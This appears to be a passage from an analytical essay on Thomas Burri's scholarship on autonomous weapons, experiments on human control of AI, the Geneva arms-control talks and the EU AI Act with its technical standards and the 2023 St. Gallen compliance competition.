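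Christen and colleagues set no number of reds at which a purchase becomes unacceptable. More reds and ambers only mean that the buyer has more to justify. They leave the weapon's lawfulness to a separate review, which Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires of the Protocol's parties. This restraint makes sense for an ethical checklist, but it leaves a determined buyer free to go ahead. The schema also leaves out software that only recommends targets to human crews, a gap that matters more now than in 2017. Such software cannot act physically, so on its own it fails the first step, although the criterion on framing describes its main danger well.

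### Letting the machine do the checking

Several of the criteria depend on an operator being able to notice a machine's mistake and step in. In a project called Meaningful Human Control of Artificial Intelligence, Burri and others examined whether operators can do this. The Swiss National Science Foundation funded the project under its "Digital Transformation" research programme, and the University of St. Gallen describes it as an experimental investigation of control.

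In the opinion paper *Who is controlling whom?*, Christen and colleagues separate an operative level, where someone carries out the tasks of a mission, from an oversight level, where someone chooses the tactics and supervises. A human or an AI can occupy either level, which gives four configurations. A human over a human is the traditional chain of command, and a human over an AI is what people usually mean by meaningful human control. Christen and colleagues set aside an AI over an AI, which in 2023 was a distant possibility. They propose to take seriously an AI over a human, where the person decides first and the AI then advises and can veto the decision.

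Their example is a terrorist's drone that appears to be carrying a bomb towards a stadium. Defenders can catch it with net guns, but the bomb will probably explode where it falls. In the usual configuration, the AI chooses to bring the drone down in a park because few people are there, and a hurried operator confirms. A kindergarten is holding its garden party in the park, and many children die. The operator takes the blame for a choice that he or she could hardly have second-guessed, and becomes what Christen and colleagues call a "moral scapegoat". In the reversed configuration, the operator looks at who is on the ground and picks another place, where more people are likely to die. The AI recommends the park instead, and the operator makes the final decision.

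The example makes responsibility clearer, but it does not show that the decisions get better. If the operator gives in to the AI, the same children die. The second operator also checks who is in the park. The first had no time to do so, and reversing the order of decisions does not create more. Christen and colleagues accept that a supervising AI could add to the time pressure, and that it would have to predict human mistakes at least as well as other humans do. They also leave open when a person may override the veto. If a person could never override it, the AI would in effect be making the decision.

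Their worry about scapegoats has some experimental support. In a study by Suzanne Tolmeijer, Christen and others, participants in simulated rescue and military missions trusted an AI more than a human expert but considered it less morally responsible. People may therefore hand grave decisions to a system they would not blame afterwards.

### How well people predict a machine

*Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023), which Burri wrote with six co-authors, compared how well people predict an AI with how well they predict another human. Such prediction is a more basic condition of control, because someone who cannot foresee that a machine is about to fail cannot stop it in time.

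The task was a computer game called lunar lander, in which a player fires a spaceship's engines to land it between two flags before time runs out. In June 2022, 119 students in Zurich played 30 practice rounds. They then watched the first 50 to 75 per cent of recorded landings, 20 by an AI and 20 by a human operator, and predicted whether each would succeed. The researchers chose recordings in which the AI and the human did equally well. Some participants knew whether the AI or the human was flying, and others did not. Participants could earn money for correct predictions and got no feedback during the task.

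| Recorded landing | Correct predictions, AI | Correct predictions, human |
|---|---|---|
| Success, pilot known | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failure, pilot known | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Success, pilot unknown | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Failure, pilot unknown | 57.5% | 66.2% |

Overall, participants were about nine percentage points better at predicting the human than the AI. Knowing who was flying made no significant difference, so Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to flying style. Humans tended to steady the ship over the middle and then descend, whereas the AI flew outside the flags and then slid along the ground between them.

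Participants predicted the AI's result correctly in roughly 58 per cent of cases, slightly less often than if they had answered "success" every time (60 per cent). They also wrongly believed that they had predicted both pilots about equally well. Participants who landed more often in the game predicted no better, but they were more confident in their predictions.

One game with student players does not establish how large the gap would be for a weapon. Most participants never completed a landing, whereas a weapons operator would train for longer and learn from feedback. The AI was a single network with an odd pattern of behaviour, and participants could not intervene while watching it. Failures were also common in the recordings and might be harder to spot in a weapon that rarely fails. Kandul and colleagues claim only that the results raise doubts about human control "in certain contexts",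 and they do not conclude that humans should replace AI.

The experiment shows that a person with a veto is not automatically in control. The finding on confidence may matter most for armies, which are likely to respond to doubts about control with more training. The study compared people of different skill and did not train anyone to a higher level, so it does not show whether more training would help. But it gives a reason to test operators on predicting the system's failures as well as on using it.

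### A treaty or the existing law?

Like Human Rights Watch, the ICRC wants a treaty. Since 2021 it has recommended new binding rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest.

On the other side, Christen and colleagues cite Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who would rather develop existing codes of conduct step by step, and Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who called a ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense". The case for relying on existing law assumes that its standards will hold, which Ian Kerr and Katie Szilagyi doubt. They argue that because humanitarian law is neutral towards new technology, ideas of military necessity will shift to accommodate autonomous weapons once armies have them. This seems to be the best argument for writing some limits down in advance.

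As far as these texts show, Burri sides neither with those who want a ban nor with those who find existing international law sufficient. He predicted a limited ban but did not call for one, and he thinks the law needs adapting in places. He and his co-authors wrote that, ideally, states would spell out meaningful human control in more detail, and that an instrument nobody joins or obeys is in no one's interest. The experiments fit the ICRC's concern about unpredictability better than they fit a general ban. They also count against any rule that an army could satisfy by putting a person in front of a screen.

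A weapons treaty would not cover the police. In 2016 officers in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives carried by a robot. Christen and colleagues consider the legal concerns about autonomous systems more serious in police work, where human rights law applies and tolerates less harm to bystanders.

### The Geneva talks up to November 2026

The review conference of December 2016 approved the proposed Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in November 2017. Four years later the treaty's sixth review conference ended without progress. According to The Japan Times (2021), Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked any move towards binding rules. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* reports that the group later received a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be.

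By March 2026 the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a report on ThePrint. The wording looks like a compromise, since the Pentagon's own directive refers to human judgment and the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) records American objections to a focus on "control". Reaching Critical Will reported that one delegation at a meeting earlier in the year wanted to prohibit any system that did not allow such control, which is close to the ban Burri had predicted. The group's chair told a United Nations committee that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. By that date, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft.

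The seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November but did not start those negotiations. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and, on the morning of 21 November, rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status remain open. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028.

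The new wording goes slightly further than the old mandate, since states are now to work on an instrument and not only on its elements. But any state can still block the result, and nine years after Burri's article there is no ban. He was more successful in predicting what states would argue about, since human control is at the centre of the draft.

In 2017, Christen and colleagues also considered whether supporters of a ban could write their own treaty outside the convention, as they did with landmines, though there was less agreement on autonomous weapons. More than 70 willing states would be enough to start, but Russia would presumably stay out, and perhaps the United States too. The landmine treaty has become a less encouraging model, since several European states have recently withdrawn from it because of the threat from Russia.

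## The EU AI Act and technical standards, 2017 to 2026

While states argued about weapons in Geneva, engineers' associations and standards bodies were already writing rules for other uses of AI. The last argument in Burri's *International Law and Artificial Intelligence* concerns this standardisation, and the article's keywords include "soft law", meaning non-binding norms that guide conduct. Burri returned to such norms in two works on the EU's AI legislation, and in 2023 he organised a competition to see whether people could apply the legislation.

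### Who writes standards, and when they bind

A technical standard sets out requirements or guidelines for a product, service or process. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) lists the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE among the prominent bodies that write them. ISO's members are national standards bodies, many of them private, and foreign ministries have no seat. *AI standardization and foreign policy* finds that European foreign-policy makers discuss AI at the United Nations and the OECD but are absent from AI standardisation, although standards also affect fundamental rights.

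Standards are not binding in themselves, but other institutions can enforce "nominally voluntary standards" in practice or by law, according to a technical report by FHI, Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute. For example, a large customer may refuse to buy anything that does not comply, or a statute may refer to the standard. Members of the World Trade Organization must also generally base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a committee's text can enter the law of a country whose diplomats never negotiated it.

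Standards bodies can also produce global texts on AI before states do. *Global Standard-Setting for Artificial Intelligence* (Bello y Villarino, 2023) finds that, of several attempts to develop AI rules across countries, only the joint work of ISO and IEC had produced a text of global character, a July 2022 standard on concepts and terminology. This seems to give a little too little credit to UNESCO, whose 193 member states had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. But neither text is binding, and an engineer would probably find the terminology standard more useful.

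### From ethics to EU law

Burri gives his fullest account of informal rule-making in a chapter for a Cambridge handbook on responsible AI, published in 2022. He describes a process of "norm diffusion", in which private bodies and experts form ethical norms, domestic legislatures adopt them, and international law follows late, if at all.

Burri starts with principles for robotics that British researchers issued in 2010. Stanford University launched a long-term study of AI in 2014, and the IEEE began a public initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2015. AI professionals drew up the Asilomar principles in 2017, and companies and civil society groups soon issued their own. By the time he wrote the chapter, most early proponents had turned to implementation, and the IEEE and ISO were developing technical standards.

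Meanwhile the EU institutions took up the same themes. The 2016 European Parliament report that suggested electronic personality also contained a rudimentary ethical code for researchers. In 2018 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, promised an ethical and legal framework. Its expert group published guidelines for "trustworthy" AI in 2019. The Commission then published a White Paper in 2020 and proposed a regulation on 21 April 2021.

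Burri then compares the proposal's duties with the ethical documents. Article 10, on training data, corresponds to calls to avoid bias, and Article 13, on transparency, to calls for explainable systems. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, corresponds to calls for safety and protection against misuse. He finds no such precursor for a fourth group of duties, which includes risk management and conformity assessment, and attributes this to the duties' procedural nature.

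Product-safety law offers a simpler explanation for the fourth group. Since the 1980s the EU has regulated many products by setting essential requirements in legislation and leaving the details to standards bodies, and the Commission applied this model to AI. The model therefore explains how companies were to comply with the proposal, though ethics may explain much of what it demanded. Resemblance is also weak evidence of influence, and Burri concedes that diffusion has no clear line of causes. The expert group's guidelines are the best evidence for his account, because the Commission asked for them and then built on them.

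Burri thinks the proposal also took on the leniency of ethics. Article 9 required the provider, the company that puts a system on the market, to reduce risks to a level "judged acceptable", and largely let the provider decide what was acceptable. Burri asks what a court would do if a provider accepted an exceptionally high risk and its enormously beneficial system then caused harm.

Burri's first reaction had been warmer. In *The New EU Legislation on Artificial Intelligence*, a primer dated the day of the proposal, Burri and von Bothmer (2021) called the proposed law "clever, well written and balanced" and saw in it "the end of unbridled freedom in all things AI". Fredrik von Bothmer worked on human rights compliance at the carmaker Daimler but wrote in a personal capacity. This reaction is compatible with Burri's later judgement, since a law can end a freedom and still impose soft duties.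 Burri and von Bothmer mainly criticised the bans on distorting behaviour and exploiting vulnerabilities, which they found vague and thought might cover social media bots that pose as ordinary users to influence voters. They doubted that such bots needed banning.

They also expected the Parliament and the member states to change the text substantially, which happened:

| Issue | Burri on the 2021 proposal | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
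|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | four | eight, including emotion recognition at work and in schools |
| Training data | must be free of errors and complete | must be so "to the best extent possible" |
| Acceptable risk | the provider judges | the provider still judges, but public bodies and some companies must assess effects on fundamental rights before using certain systems |
| Explanations | no substantive right to explicable AI | people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions can demand an explanation |
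| Lawsuits by individuals | an open question | a right to complain to an authority, but no claim to damages under the Act itself |
| General-purpose models | not among the three categories he describes | a separate chapter of duties |

The last part of the chapter is about international law, which Burri calls a bystander. The OECD's five principles of 2019 were highly abstract and did not address bias directly. UNESCO was still debating its text. He makes a partial exception for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, whose recommendation on algorithms had distinguished high from low risk before the Commission's proposal did. He argues that a substantial treaty would be hard to achieve because legislatures would already have locked in their own rules, and that it could only re-enact a consensus reached elsewhere.

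His detailed evidence comes only from the EU, which is an unusual legislature because treaties created it and a single regulation binds 27 states. In 2022, the spread of these norms beyond the EU was still a forecast. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, fits that forecast because it also places extra duties on "high-impact" systems. But a company can also respond to regulation by leaving a market. Meta declined to release an advanced model in the EU and cited regulatory uncertainty, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026).

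### How a standard fills in a duty

The Act relies on standards most heavily for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or AI that serves as a safety component in a machine. Under Article 12 such a system must automatically record events, so that people can trace how it has functioned to a degree appropriate to its purpose. A company that makes delivery robots might wonder whether to store every camera image, every change of course or only the collisions. The route to an answer has four steps:

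1. The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for a standard on logging.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, prepares a draft, and national standards bodies vote on it.
3. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
4. Authorities must then presume that a robot built to the standard complies with Article 12, as far as the standard covers that duty.

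The company may log events differently, but it must then show that its own method satisfies Article 12. An authority can also rebut the presumption. Few small companies will want to prove compliance without the standard, so the voluntary standard becomes the normal way to comply. The EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott* (2016), a case about building materials, that a harmonised standard of this kind forms part of EU law.

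Standards might also make the soft duties that Burri criticised stricter. A risk-management standard that set limits for particular hazards would give the provider less freedom to decide what is acceptable, but his objection would still apply if the standard only prescribed another procedure.

### The Grand Challenge

Burri got the idea for his competition at the robot contest in Pomona. In an interview with Zakrevskaya (2023), in *University of St.Gallen Grand Challenge*, he said the competition could help implement the Act but might also "reveal deficiencies in the Act itself". The Swiss defence procurement office, which had paid for the evaluation schema for robots, supported the event. More than 30 teams applied. The organisers chose twelve from ten countries for their competence, credibility and diversity, according to Vörös and Boucher (2023), in *EU AI Law Under Stress Test*.

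The final took place in St. Gallen on 18 and 19 July 2023, after a practice day with robots at an army training site. Companies brought real products, including a stair-climbing robot from the start-up Swiss-Mile and a Deutsche Telekom system that blocks fraudulent calls. Each provider gave a 30-minute presentation, and each team then had about 15 minutes for questions. The teams had until eight the next morning to hand in a report of up to 13 pages on four applications.

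A seven-member jury, mostly lawyers and chaired by the former German constitutional judge Andreas Paulus, chose two finalists from the reports: the Conformity Mavericks from Spain and the LegalAIzers, led by Stellenbosch University in South Africa. Both then had two hours to prepare an oral assessment of a Mercedes-Benz application based on ChatGPT. The jury could not choose between them and split the prize of CHF 100,000, which was meant for further research (University of St. Gallen, *International experts test the new EU law on artificial intelligence*, 2023). One juror sat on the Mercedes board, which hardly matters for choosing between two teams but means the result is not an independent verdict on the product.

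The teams devised their own methods. Scantamburlo, Falcarin and colleagues (2024) describe their team's method in *Software Systems Compliance with the AI Act*. The team first determined a system's risk class and then went through a checklist of the duties for that class. For high-risk systems, it scored progress on each group of duties from 1 ("not initiated") to 5 ("completed"), and then listed recommendations in order of urgency. The team had met every two weeks for six months and rehearsed on a real system.

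Burri (2023), in *A challenge for the law and artificial intelligence*, presents the event as a new type of challenge that borrows its format from engineering and computer science. Participants found it difficult to assign risk classes because the Act refers to other product laws. Hine (2023), one of the LegalAIzers, recalls in *ER 18* working out overnight whether a robot counted as machinery and whether a product was an in vitro medical device. The team at first thought an application designed to nudge its users might be prohibited, but finally classed it as low-risk.

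Some companies had thought little about risk. In *Regulating AI to ensure Fundamental Human Rights*, Dinneen, Batura and colleagues (2023) report that the maker of a robot for public spaces saw no further risks because the robot could detect and avoid people. The company had not considered that the robot might run over a pet, or lose power and block an ambulance. Providers also struggled to understand what Article 12 required them to log. Lorenz Wellhausen, a co-founder of Swiss-Mile, told Vörös and Boucher that many of the Act's requirements were impossible to meet without suitable logging and monitoring, and that his company still had time to plan for them.

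Scantamburlo and colleagues concluded that compliance with the Act was workable, as did Dinneen and colleagues. The competition supports only the narrower claim that well-prepared specialists can produce a plausible assessment in a day. No authority or court checked whether the assessments were right, and Dinneen and colleagues compare the exercise to judging a car's safety by listening to its engineers. By their count, the jury had a few hours for 44 reports. The event also did not measure the cost of compliance, and Hine thought most of the companies had much left to do. Comparing how often different teams put the same product in the same risk class would have been more informative than ranking the teams.

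The law also changed afterwards. The teams worked with the Parliament's version, in which Article 4a set out general principles for all AI systems. Dinneen and colleagues considered these principles even more important than the specific duties for high-risk systems, but negotiators later removed the article. Their complaint about Article 12 still partly applies, because the final text specifies what purposes the logs must serve but, for most systems, not which events to record. A competition held before a law is final seems better at finding such gaps than at proving that the law will work.

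### Late standards

Dinneen and colleagues had hoped standards would fill the gaps. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. In 2026, *Automated regulatory compliance for AI systems in the security domain* still described JTC 21's standards as under development.

The Act began to apply in stages in February 2025, starting with the bans, and most duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026. Because of the delay, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to tie those duties to the availability of standards and other support. They would apply by December 2027 at the latest to stand-alone systems such as hiring software, and by August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The proposal would make the start of binding legal duties depend partly on a committee's progress, which is a stronger dependence on standards than anything in Burri's chapter.

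Late standards are only part of the difficulty. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, describe the EU's digital laws as entangled and partly contradictory. Micklitz and Sartor (2024) argue that compliance is feasible only if companies and authorities develop the procedures, skills and tools for it. The 2026 study of compliance checkers examines some existing tools, which ask a user to describe a system, fill in a questionnaire or upload documents, and then assess the system against the Act, much as the teams in St. Gallen did.

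Other critics object to the model itself. Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, doubt that a regime built on product-safety law can adequately protect fundamental rights. A technical committee of engineers and company representatives can specify how to measure a hiring program's error rates for men and for women, but it has no special authority to decide how large a difference society should tolerate, which is a political question.

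Defenders reply that standards can keep up with technology. ICC calls their ability to evolve alongside AI an important advantage over other mechanisms, and stresses that standards bodies are rules-based and open to many stakeholders. The Commission can also refuse to publish a reference to a poor standard, or write its own specifications. These are real safeguards, but the claim that standards can keep up looks weak when they have taken longer than the legislation. The delay also complicates Burri's contrast between quick informal norm-making and slow international law. Ethical principles probably spread so fast because they were vague, and turning them into requirements that an engineer can test took much longer.

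### A treaty after all

On 17 May 2024 the Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which BIICL's *AI in the courts* calls the first fully binding international treaty in this field. The convention is the best evidence against Burri's claim that international law had been pushed aside. It was not especially late either, since the EU's member states gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May.

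The convention's content fits his prediction better. It consists largely of general principles, gives each party considerable freedom in how it deals with private companies, and exempts national defence. The EU intends to implement it through the AI Act, so for the 27 member states the convention mostly confirms rules they already have. Some people want states to do more, and an article on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, discusses a proposed world AI organisation, founded by treaty, that could harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. This would return some control over standard-setting to states.

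Switzerland, Burri's own country, is a clearer exception to his account. It plans to ratify the convention instead of adopting the EU's Act, and a draft law is due for consultation in early 2027, according to SATW's *Regulating AI* (2026). The report covers a conference held in March by the University of St. Gallen's Law & Tech Lab, which Burri had co-founded three years earlier. Here the treaty comes before domestic law, the conventional order that he thought AI had upset. A Swiss robot maker that wants to sell in the EU will still have to comply with the AI Act, and will probably consult the Act's standards more often than the convention.
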